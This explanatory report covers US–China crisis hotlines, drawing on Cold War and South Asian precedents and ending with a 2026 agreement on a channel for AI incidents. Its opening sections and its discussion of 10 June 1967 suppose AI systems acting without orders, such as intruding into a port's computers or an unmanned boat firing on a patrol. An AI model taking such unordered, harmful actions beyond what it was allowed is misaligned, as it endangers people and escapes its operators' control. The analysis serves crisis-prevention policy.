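# US–China Crisis Communication and the Risk of Mistaking AI Incidents for Attacks

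## What a crisis hotline does, and what earlier ones achieved

A crisis channel is an agreed way for two governments or militaries to reach each other quickly when something dangerous happens. One kind is a hotline, a dedicated link that stays open between two fixed points. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the most famous hotline in 1963. The United States and China agreed on a line between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. In September 2026 they agreed to set up another for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI).

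Suppose an AI system on servers in one country breaks into the computers of a port in the other, or an unmanned boat opens fire on a patrol. The affected government has to work out who was behind the event and whether a government ordered it, a process called attribution. Misattribution means blaming the wrong actor or mistaking an unordered act for an ordered one. Accidents, malfunctions, the acts of third parties and an AI system's own acts are all unordered if no government directed them. Crisis channels are needed because the affected government may not find out in time that an act was unordered.

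An AI-enabled incident here means a harmful or alarming event that an AI system carried out, caused or wrongly reported. Wrong reports matter as much as the other two because they can provoke a response to something that never happened. The fear is that such incidents will lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side reads an act as more hostile than the other side intended. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, use that term more narrowly, for leaders or operators who inflame a situation by using AI badly, and class malfunctions separately as accidents. They see a role for hotlines in both cases, because a call can help establish who or what was responsible.

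A crisis channel can help only if a message arrives quickly and intact, it reaches someone with the authority to hold fire, and that person believes it. People who write about hotlines often call all of this "communication", and Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, found several competing ideas of communication in the institutional accounts of nuclear hotlines. The three steps can fail for different reasons. Engineers can solve most transmission problems, but whether a message reaches the right person depends on how a government passes information upward, and whether that person believes it depends on what else they know.

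### The Washington–Moscow link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through slow diplomatic channels. One message from Khrushchev took more than twelve hours to process, according to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013). At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and, as Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), based decisions on speculation about what Moscow intended.

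Two months later US officials proposed a direct link at a disarmament conference. In a paper about misattribution, they wrote that people can see hostile intent where none exists and mistake accidents or unauthorised acts for deliberate ones, and that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August.

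This link was a teletype connection, not the red telephone of popular culture: an operator typed at one end and a machine printed the text at the other. One reason for using text was to give the reader time to study a message before responding, an advantage that Freeman and McFarland (2026) note in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, an article on US–Chinese crisis communication. Leaders can go over the exact words with advisers instead of improvising through an interpreter on the telephone, and both capitals end up with the same record. Language was another reason. An Associated Press caption from August 1963, reproduced by the Crypto Museum, describes the use of both Russian and English on the line as a protection against translation errors. Text also lets an operator confirm that a message has arrived before anyone has decided how to answer it, a feature that Freeman and McFarland would like to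 see in a future line to Beijing.

For almost four years the operators sent little of substance. The first real message came on 5 June 1967, the day war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and by the time the war ended on 10 June, Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had exchanged twenty messages, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode.

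The archival notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* record the timing of hotline messages. On the evening of 6 June, operators in Moscow sent a message at 6:07, Washington time. It arrived at 6:10, a translator had finished a sight translation by 6:12, and Johnson had it at 6:15. He approved a reply at 7:45, but it was not sent until 8:23 and reached Moscow at 8:28. Transmission took three to five minutes each way that evening, far less time than the offices at either end took.

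Reaching the right person was harder. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, he had to have the line extended to the White House, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a web collection of the declassified messages. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, said the Soviets asked more than once when the President would be at the machine and would not start the exchange without him. Thompson had helped to handle the messages and went through them again in 1968 for the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

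Thompson also recalled a failure inside the Soviet government. On the morning of 6 June, Johnson proposed that both powers back a ceasefire together with a withdrawal of troops. Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours. In the meantime, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without the withdrawal that Kosygin wanted. The hotline did not improve Moscow's communication with its own ambassador.

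### The attack on the USS Liberty

The hotline exchange most similar to the AI problem took place on 8 June 1967. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 of its crew. The US Sixth Fleet sent armed aircraft towards the ship. Egypt was at war and had Soviet backing, so both Cairo and Moscow might have thought the United States was joining the fighting.

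The declassified cables in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* give the sequence in Washington time. The Pentagon's command centre heard of the attack at 9:11 a.m. At 10:15 Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, told the Soviet chargé d'affaires by telephone that eight aircraft were on their way to investigate and had no other purpose. Nobody in Washington yet knew who had attacked. The command centre learned at 10:45 that Israel had admitted the error and apologised, and Kohler passed this on at 11:00. Johnson's hotline message to Kosygin, with the same explanation and a request to inform the "proper parties", left at 11:17 and arrived at 11:24. Kosygin's answer left Moscow at 12:20, after he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

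The hotline did all three jobs, and the government whose coast the aircraft were approaching learned why they were there. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow wrote that same day that the link existed for this kind of situation, to prevent the misreading of military moves in an intense crisis. Thompson thought it "a very successful use" and said it had made a big impression on the Russians.

Both men worked for Johnson, and neither Rostow's note nor Thompson's recollection establishes that Moscow would have misread the flight without the hotline message. The ordinary telephone call to the chargé came an hour earlier, so the hotline added the President's own authority, in writing, delivered directly to the Soviet leadership. The message also left out that the fleet's commander had declared the attackers hostile and had authorised the pilots to use force, "including destruction", to protect the ship.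 His order to recall all strikes is timed at the equivalent of 10:40 in Washington, more than half an hour before Johnson's message went out, so the message may have explained a mission that was already ending. If a pilot had opened fire first, the same message would have looked to Moscow like a deception.

The limits of the line showed two days later, when Israeli troops were advancing in Syria and Kosygin threatened to act, by military means if necessary, unless Israel stopped within hours. Johnson sent a calm reply, but later that morning Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about a halt did not match what was happening. Miller uses this exchange to argue that a hotline only carries messages and can inflame a crisis as easily as calm it. Johnson's side could not establish over the hotline whether Israel had stopped, so Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, tried to find out through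 friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus. By Thompson's account, tension eased once the televised proceedings of the UN Security Council, which both capitals could see for themselves, showed that Israel regarded a ceasefire as in effect.

On 8 June Johnson was explaining what his own forces were doing, which he knew and controlled, while on 10 June he was vouching for another country's forces. A government whose AI system has acted without orders may be closer to Johnson's position on 10 June, because it may not fully know or control what the system does.

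### A duty to notify

The 1963 memorandum gave the United States and the Soviet Union a hotline but let them decide when to use it. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (State Department text), which both governments signed on 30 September 1971, required them to notify each other of certain events.

Under Article 2, each side must notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 extends the duty to notify to cases where a warning system detects unidentified objects, or where someone appears to be disrupting the system or its communications, again if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. For other unexplained nuclear incidents,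 Article 5 requires each side to act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation, and allows it to inform the other or ask for information. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline.

The word "unexplained" in the agreement lets a government report an event before it understands it, so officials have no excuse to wait for an inquiry to end. Both sides have also already agreed that accidents can happen, which should make a report of one under Article 2 a little easier to believe than an improvised excuse.

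The duty to notify under the 1971 agreement covers only nuclear events, and each side judges for itself whether an event meets the threshold. There is no procedure for checking the other side's reports, so a government planning an attack could send a false notice of an accident. The agreement made silence harder to justify, but it did little to make a message more trustworthy when the recipient had strong reasons to doubt it.

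### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and the 2016 warning

Another drawback of a rarely used hotline is that any message on it is a notable event in itself. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add a more routine channel alongside theirs, with a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital and a direct satellite link between them for text and graphics. The centers began work on 1 April 1988. The American center is in the State Department and the Soviet one, now Russian, is in the defence ministry, according to the State Department's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*.

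They mostly exchange routine notices of missile launches, inspections and major exercises, in formats both sides have agreed on beforehand. The State Department says explicitly that they have no crisis-management role and do not replace the hotline. Each side has a desk staffed day and night by people used to handling the other side's messages. This provides a way to deliver messages but does less to reach someone with the authority to act, because the officer who receives a notice can only pass it on.

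In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to cyber incidents. Their joint statement (White House, 2013) authorised the use of the centers' link for urgent messages that could reduce "the risk of misperception, escalation and conflict". The two governments also connected their computer emergency teams, which exchange technical data about malicious software, and planned a direct line between senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin. Either government could now use the centers to ask whether the other was behind a cyber incident. The accompanying fact sheet, quoted in Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013), called such requests "formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern".

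The known test came three years later, on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. CyberScoop reported that the White House used the centers' link to contact Moscow about malicious activity against state election systems. In part of the message, which a senior official gave to NBC, Washington said that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace and that it would hold Russia to that law. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The Americans sent more technical detail after their first message. Moscow denied any connection and replied that it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

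The message reached an official Russian address without trouble, but it is much harder to say whether it changed anything. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". But before the message was sent, Obama had confronted Putin in person on 5 September, and on 7 October his national security adviser, Susan Rice, had handed the Russian ambassador a written warning and the government had publicly blamed Russia. Rice told the committee that deterrence probably had some effect, but that nobody could be completely sure. She said that, from the American side, the real message had been delivered in September. She valued the cyber line because it was not escalatory and because it answered a frequent Russian complaint that Washington failed to use official channels.

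Another intelligence official thought the October text "muddled" because it set no clear line and named no consequence. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), an article on the specialist blog Electrospaces, adds that the link was an odd channel for a warning, since it was meant for technical information about intrusions that one side might misread. The administration probably chose it because it carried written messages and was less dramatic than the leaders' hotline.

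The Russian denial also illustrates why asking a government whether it was responsible is of limited use, because guilty and innocent governments will both usually deny it. Suppose a guilty government denies responsibility nine times in ten and an innocent one always does. By Bayes' rule, a denial then multiplies the odds of innocence by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A message is much stronger evidence if an innocent government can send it easily and a guilty one cannot, for instance because it includes computer logs that the recipient can check, or because the sender shuts down the offending system while the other side watches. A hotline is therefore useful mainly for delivering such evidence.

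### Norway's rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage rocket larger than those usually launched there. Norway had informed Russia and other governments weeks in advance, giving a range of dates because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions. The US–Soviet launch notices did not cover Norwegian research rockets, so Norway used ordinary diplomatic correspondence.

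The notice never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. They saw a large rocket climbing fast off the Norwegian coast and dropping its stages, on a path that could have been that of a Trident missile from an American submarine. Planners on both sides had long worried that a single high-altitude explosion would blind the radars ahead of a larger attack, so even a lone missile could signal the start of a nuclear war. The warning went up the chain to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is a portable terminal that links a Russian president to the nuclear command. Within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch, as planned.

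Analysts still disagree about how dangerous those minutes were. Relations were good in 1995, nothing else pointed to an attack, and Yeltsin's remark may have been partly for show. But the alert still happened, even though Russian officials had received a truthful letter about the launch in good time. The letter never reached the officers watching the radar, and the alarm ended only when the rocket's trajectory showed that it was not a threat.

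A crisis channel between capitals would not have fixed this. Russia could have used it to question Oslo quickly, but the answer was already in Moscow. The same failure could happen in any large government that is told of an AI incident, if the office that receives the message cannot quickly reach the operators who are looking at the intrusion or the drone.

### India's missile, March 2022

Unlike Norway, which gave notice that the receiver then lost, India gave no prompt notice when one of its missiles flew into Pakistan. On the evening of 9 March 2022 a supersonic missile, widely identified as a BrahMos cruise missile, was launched from northern India, turned towards Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres inside the country. Pakistan's air-defence centre tracked it for about seven minutes. The missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody, but it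 damaged some property.

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors of military operations, who use it routinely, and Miller lists a separate nuclear hotline from 2004. Yet the first public account came from Pakistan's military, on 10 March. India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch only on the evening of 11 March, about two days after it happened, in a press statement that blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and expressed regret. Pakistan's foreign ministry demanded to know why India had not informed it immediately, questioned whether the explanation was complete and asked for a joint investigation. India declined and held its own inquiry. It found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and dismissed three of them in August.

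The episode stayed small mostly because of luck and Pakistani restraint. There was only one missile, it hit nothing important, and the two countries were not in a crisis at the time. India's admission came too late to influence Pakistan's first decisions. It probably helped afterwards, and the dismissals probably helped more, because governments are reluctant to admit that their air force lost control of a missile, and an embarrassing statement is better evidence than a convenient one, for the reasons given above about denials.

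The seven-minute flight left too little time for a hotline to prevent the impact, but a call could still have informed the more dangerous decision about whether to retaliate, which can take hours. Even in the Liberty case, the best precedent, more than two hours passed between the first report in Washington and the arrival of Johnson's message in Moscow. A call from New Delhi within the same interval would have reached Pakistani commanders while they were still trying to work out what had hit them.

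It is not fully clear why India made no such call. Officials may have been embarrassed, or they may have wanted to establish what their own people had done before saying anything. The two countries have notification agreements, but the 2005 agreement covers flight tests of ballistic missiles and the 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons. Neither required India to report the accidental launch of a conventional cruise missile, or to call before it could explain the launch.

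## How US–China military channels were built, cut in 2022 and partly restored

The United States and China have no agreement like the 1971 one that required Washington and Moscow to report nuclear accidents to each other. Since 1998 they have set up telephone links, annual meetings and voluntary rules, often soon after a dispute. The earliest came out of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China test-fired missiles near Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims, and the US Navy sent aircraft carriers to the area. In January 1998 the two militaries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. That April the two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, as Freeman and McFarland recount.

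A line between the defence ministries took longer. US officials proposed one in the early 2000s, but the two sides didn't agree on it until February 2008. The year before, China had destroyed a satellite in a missile test and kept American warships out of Hong Kong ahead of a storm. The line, called the Defense Telephone Link, gained a video connection in 2015. In 2014 Washington indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and Beijing walked out of a joint group on cybersecurity, but the two governments also agreed two memoranda on military activities that year. They set up a working group on crisis communications in 2020, the same year Washington closed the Chinese consulate in Houston.

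Only some of these channels can be used to communicate in an emergency. At the maritime talks, officers review past incidents, and the 2014 rules of behaviour set out what ship and aircraft crews should do when they meet. Both may help prevent a collision, but neither can be used to send Beijing a message when one happens.

Channels also differ in how much evidence there is that they work. The two governments have announced some channels without testing them. They test others, in effect, through routine meetings and scheduled calls, which show that the equipment works and that the right people know each other. A channel has been useful in a crisis only if someone called because of a danger and someone with authority answered.

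| Channel | Year | Who is at each end | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential telephone link | 1998 | The two presidents | Fast, direct talks between leaders | In place, but leaders usually speak by arrangement |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Officers and defence officials | Regular talks on safety at sea and in the air | Active: Beijing cancelled the meetings in 2022, they resumed in 2024, and the latest ended on 20 November 2026 |
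| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | 2005 | Senior defence officials | Yearly policy talks, in recent years mostly about crisis management | Beijing cancelled them in 2022; two rounds took place in 2024 |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008; video from 2015 | Defence ministers and top generals | Urgent calls; notices of major military activities | Used in 2020; never formally cut, but Beijing refused a call in 2023 |
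| Memorandum on notifying major military activities | 2014 | The two defence ministries | Voluntary notices | Announced; not among the 2022 cuts |
| Memorandum on rules of behaviour | 2014 | Crews of ships and aircraft | Safe conduct in encounters | Active: both militaries reviewed it in November 2026 |
| Space hotline | 2015 | Officials who track objects in orbit | Warnings about collisions and other hazards | Announced; no publicly known use in a crisis |
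| Cybercrime hotline | 2016 | Law-enforcement and security officials | Urgent questions about cybercrime | Announced; no publicly known use in a crisis |
| Joint staff dialogue | 2017 | The two joint staffs | Contact between top generals | Calls unanswered in 2022; video meeting in December 2023 |
| Crisis Communications Working Group | 2020 | Mid-level defence officials | Planning how to communicate in a crisis | Active: fourth meeting on 2–3 November 2026 |
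| Memorandum on crisis communication and prevention | Agreed in principle, 2026 | The two militaries | Stronger military crisis communications | Announced; no reported signature |

The space and cybercrime hotlines have left the thinnest record, which is unfortunate because the cybercrime hotline is the closest thing on the list to a channel for a computer intrusion. Paul Haenle, a former White House adviser on China, argued in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021) that even if the two countries reopened their older mechanisms, they would still lack ways to reduce uncertainty in outer space and cyberspace. His assessment suggests that the two hotlines were not working at the time.

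The best evidence of a channel in use comes from the end of Donald Trump's first term. General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021. Beijing feared that Trump might order an attack, and Milley told Li that none was coming. The South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip* gives the dates of both calls, which became public only months later. Freeman and McFarland count the October call as a success for the Defense Telephone Link but give part of the credit to Track 2 talks, unofficial meetings of experts and retired officers that had conveyed Chinese worries to the Pentagon.

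There may have been other successes. Haenle, who was on the National Security Council staff in 2009 when Chinese fishing vessels harassed the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, writes that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the matter. He adds that incidents officers settle quietly tend to stay out of the news. The public record therefore probably makes the channels look somewhat worse than they are, although it is unlikely to omit many successes in major crises.

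### What happens when Washington calls

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, a hotline call to Beijing goes through several stages. The Chinese side receives a notification, agrees to talk and schedules a time before the conversation happens. Officials need approval at each stage, and the protocol allows 48 hours for a response. The only Chinese hotlines that Jamestown found to work without this delay connect brigades and battalions on the border with India.

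Two days is a long time in a military incident. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* reached Moscow little more than two hours after the first report. The normal procedure allows a Chinese official to take the full 48 hours to answer a call about a drone or an intrusion, and the American side could not tell that delay from a refusal.

The Chinese official who eventually answers the telephone may also have little power. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, controls the PLA. China's defence minister mainly conducts military diplomacy, and Dong Jun, who took the post in December 2023, did not get the seat on the commission that his predecessors had held. In a 2024 analysis of the ministerial line, the Jamestown Foundation judged that he had no real power to make decisions. Dong can pass an American defence secretary's message to the commission, a role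 much like that of the duty officers in the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

This mismatch caused trouble as soon as Lloyd Austin became US defence secretary in January 2021. He wanted to speak to General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the commission, whom James Mattis had met as defence secretary three years before. Haenle describes three failed attempts by May 2021. Chinese media said Austin had broken protocol by not asking for the defence minister, General Wei Fenghe. Austin eventually asked for Wei instead, and the two spoke for the first time on 20 April 2022, according to Military Times' *Pentagon chief speaks for 1st time to Chinese counterpart* (2022).

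Contact had been shrinking for years by then. Haenle counts 41 exchanges between the two militaries in 2014 and fewer than twenty a year under Trump. Neither government was solely to blame. The Trump administration abandoned a high-level diplomatic and security dialogue in 2019, and in 2020 a video meeting under the maritime agreement did not take place. American officials accused China of not turning up, while Chinese officials said Washington had tried to force a meeting before the two sides had settled the agenda. The maritime talks resumed in 2021. Austin met Wei in Singapore in June 2022. Milley spoke to Li on 7 July, a date taken from Global Village Space's summary of Politico's reporting, but the generals had stopped talking again less than four weeks later.

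### What Beijing cancelled in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2–3 August 2022. Senior American officials rarely visit the island, and Beijing treats such visits as support for Taiwanese independence. China responded with large military exercises around Taiwan. Some analysts call the episode the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis, a label that USIP's *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (2025) repeats with some caution.

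On 5 August Beijing published eight countermeasures. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), uses the word "canceling" for the three military items and "suspending" for the other five. The three cancellations were:

- talks between theatre commanders, the officers who run each military's forces in a region
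- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement

Beijing suspended climate talks and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and narcotics. It did not suspend economic and trade talks, and PBS's *China cuts off vital US contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* links this to Chinese hopes that Joe Biden would lift Trump's tariffs.

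What Beijing cancelled matters more than its choice of "cancel", which sounds more final than "suspend". It cancelled meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement but did not withdraw from the agreement. The first item was smaller than the English text implies. The translation in *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes it as a phone call between theatre leaders. Commanders at that level held their first publicly known call only in 2024, so the two sides seem never to have held such a call before Beijing cancelled it. The policy talks were a more serious loss, because they had run since 2005 and Beijing had never called them off before.

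None of the eight items covered the Defense Telephone Link, the direct line between the chiefs of staff, the two 2014 memoranda, the presidential link or the crisis communications group. So on paper, Beijing had cut off discussions about avoiding a crisis but kept every line for talking during one.

In practice, those lines were already failing. Politico, citing three people with knowledge of the attempts, reported on 5 August that Chinese officers had not returned several calls from Austin and Milley that week. The South China Morning Post explained that the direct lines still existed but the Chinese side had not answered them. The PLA was exercising around Taiwan during those same days, when an accident was more likely than usual and a conversation about it would have been most useful.

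American officials and experts called the silence reckless. The Chinese defence ministry replied on 8 August that it was justified in cancelling the dialogues because Washington had stirred up tension over Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post's *China 'justified' in cancelling defence talks with US*. That reply does not explain why Chinese officers left a working telephone unanswered. They had done so before, and there are several competing explanations.

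For anyone planning for an AI incident, the unanswered calls are more worrying than the cancelled meetings, because a government that gets no answer has to guess whether the other side is angry, undecided or preparing an attack. A cancelled meeting comes with notice, so the government can prepare for it.

### A minister under sanctions

The first attempt to repair the channels came in November 2022, when Biden met Xi and the two governments announced that they would resume a range of the dialogues Beijing had shut down, according to a later news report carried by Setopati. Austin also spoke to Wei that month. But in February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, an American fighter shot it down, and Beijing refused Austin's call about it. At the end of February, the Pentagon said that Austin and Wei had not spoken since November, according to Stars and Stripes (2023).

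In March 2023 Beijing replaced Wei with General Li Shangfu. Li had been under US sanctions since 2018, when Washington penalised him and the PLA weapons-buying department he ran for purchasing Russian fighter aircraft and air-defence missiles. The sanctions froze any assets he had in the United States and barred him from getting a US visa. They did not forbid Austin to talk to him, and the Pentagon argued that the two could meet in a third country.

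Beijing wanted Washington to lift its sanctions on China's defence minister before any meeting. Washington would have had to make a concession on an unrelated matter to get the meeting, while Beijing did not want its minister to sit down as an equal with a government that was punishing him. These positions produced a deadlock, though neither required refusing dialogue in principle. When Austin proposed a meeting at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, Beijing declined. Austin called this unfortunate in Tokyo on 1 June, as Yamaguchi (2023) reported in *US defense secretary calls China's refusal to meet unfortunate*. The two men shook hands at the conference dinner but had no substantive conversation.

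The sanctions gave Beijing a specific grievance about contact at ministerial level, but they don't explain the whole freeze of 2023. Beijing refused the balloon call in February, when Wei was still minister, and the maritime meetings stayed cancelled even though they did not involve the minister. In August Mara Karlin, a senior Pentagon official, was still saying that the Chinese "have not been enthusiastic" about opening channels (The Washington Times, 2023).

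A purge inside the PLA removed the obstacle without either government giving way. Li disappeared from public view in late August 2023, and Beijing dismissed him in October. His successor, Dong, was not under US sanctions.

### The restoration of 2023 and 2024

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, privately in Vienna and Malta during 2023. These talks made possible the Biden–Xi summit near San Francisco on 15 November, according to *Don't Blink*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute. At the summit, the two presidents agreed to resume high-level military contacts, the policy talks and the maritime meetings, and to arrange phone calls between theatre commanders. The agreement reversed all three military cancellations that Beijing had announced in August 2022.

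After the announcement, General Charles Q. Brown, who had succeeded Milley, spoke by video with General Liu Zhenli, the head of China's joint staff, on 21 December 2023. The policy talks took place in Washington in January 2024, and officers met in Hawaii in early April for the first maritime talks since the suspension. Austin spoke to Dong by video on 16 April. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes the call as one of many conversations that American officials were having to improve relations. The two men met in person in Singapore at the end of May.

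Theatre commanders were the last to make contact. On 9 or 10 September 2024, depending on the time zone, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Indo-Pacific, held a video call with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. This was the most useful new contact of the period for handling accidents, because commanders at this level know where their ships and aircraft are and can tell them to back off. But it was a single scheduled call. The Jamestown Foundation, writing shortly afterwards, found no record of a standing hotline between theatre commanders and described the idea as largely theoretical even in authoritative Chinese writing.

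Almost everything Beijing had cancelled in 2022 had therefore resumed at least once within a year of the summit, but most of it consisted of scheduled meetings. Nobody had shown that a Chinese officer would answer an unexpected call, and Beijing could still easily cancel the meetings. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks, which had begun only the previous November, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later Dong declined to meet Austin at a regional conference in Laos, again objecting to the arms sales. In *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, Robertson (2024) describes this as the first breakdown in the defence talks in a year.

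The maritime talks went ahead that same month. Beijing could express its anger by refusing a publicised meeting between ministers while lower-ranking officers kept discussing safety. This is some improvement on August 2022, when it stopped both. Lower-level talks may also be more likely than ministers' meetings to survive the next quarrel, but this is only one case, and Beijing has stopped the maritime talks before.

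### Turnover on both sides

Military contact was sparse at first after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Maritime talks in Shanghai in April were the first under the new administration, and CSIS, writing after the Geneva trade talks in May, had still seen no public sign of senior-level military talks. According to the CSIS essay, Trump likes to deal with Xi directly, whereas Xi prefers envoys to settle matters before the leaders meet, so each leader's approach tends to hold up the other's.

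Many of the people who had rebuilt the channels were also leaving. Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025. Beijing placed Liu, the general Brown had spoken to in the December 2023 call, under investigation in January 2026, during a purge of the Central Military Commission. CSIS had described Xi's earlier removals from the commission as unprecedented since Mao's time. Wei and Li, the two ministers Austin had tried to deal with, were both detained and given suspended death sentences, according to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026).

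After a purge, someone calling on a crisis channel may not know who now holds the post at the other end or how much that person can decide. An officer who has watched colleagues go to prison also has good reason not to improvise with a foreign government. This caution is hard to measure from outside, but it would make an already slow system slower.

Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, met Dong in Malaysia on 31 October 2025. He announced shortly afterwards that they had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate" any problems, and that they would meet again to settle the details. The Watch's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025), an article in a magazine for military and security professionals, reports the announcement and states that direct talks between the militaries had never restarted after 2022, yet it also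 lists the theatre commanders' call, the policy talks and the maritime talks. These statements are mostly consistent if "direct talks" means a dependable line for emergencies. That reading matches a Politico passage quoted in the article, which says the meetings had not produced a reliable crisis link at the top or between forces at sea and in the air.

Freeman and McFarland called Hegseth's announcement a ritual that American defence secretaries had performed for decades, and expected it to have little practical effect. The following months gave some support to their view. Hegseth spoke at the Shangri-La Dialogue in May 2026, but the Chinese military sent Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at its National Defense University, instead of a minister. In August several sources claimed that Trump was losing patience with Hegseth over the stalled war with Iran. The Star's *Claims Hegseth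 'on verge of losing job' raise questions* (2026) reported the resulting doubts about defence ties with Beijing. China had some reason to hesitate before building ties with a counterpart who might soon be gone.

### The agreement of September 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications and set up a separate channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account, China Military Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the AI channel among eight numbered outcomes, along with tariff reductions and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo. In an unnumbered paragraph at the end, it reports that the two militaries will write a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, and will finish it "as soon as possible".

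*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes this as an agreement to sign a memorandum and calls the Chinese statement light on details. The governments did not say who would be at each end of any new line, how fast an official would have to answer, or whether the arrangement would remain in place through a dispute over Taiwan. At this stage they had only promised to put their commitments in writing, which was closer to Hegseth's announcement of the previous year than to the theatre commanders' call.

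Working-level officials did meet to discuss it. The crisis communications group, now called the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, gathered in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In a statement carried by Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the Pentagon called the meeting annual and mentioned "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese defence ministry counted it as the fourth, so if the count starts in 2020, the group has met in only about half the years since. The lead officials were Cynthia Carras, who runs the Pentagon's policy office for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, the deputy director of a PLA liaison bureau. Officials at that level can draft procedures but have no authority to order a ship to hold fire.

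On 13 November, reporters asked Chen Xi, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, about possible visits to China by the US defence secretary and the American commander in the Pacific. Chen neither confirmed nor denied the visits, but said that the two sides were coordinating on dialogue at various levels (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026).

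By 2026 the maritime talks were the steadiest part of the relationship. Officers met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules of behaviour and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). These reviews could be a natural place to discuss unmanned vessels and aircraft, since they already cover close encounters and unsafe manoeuvres. But they take place months after an incident, so an officer cannot use them to explain a malfunction while the other side is deciding whether to shoot.

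Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. At a three-way summit with Russia the same day, Xi called for regular high-level exchanges and for "establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", which suggests that he considered the existing ones insufficient. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes both meetings and the year's military contacts in some detail, but does not report that the memorandum was signed.

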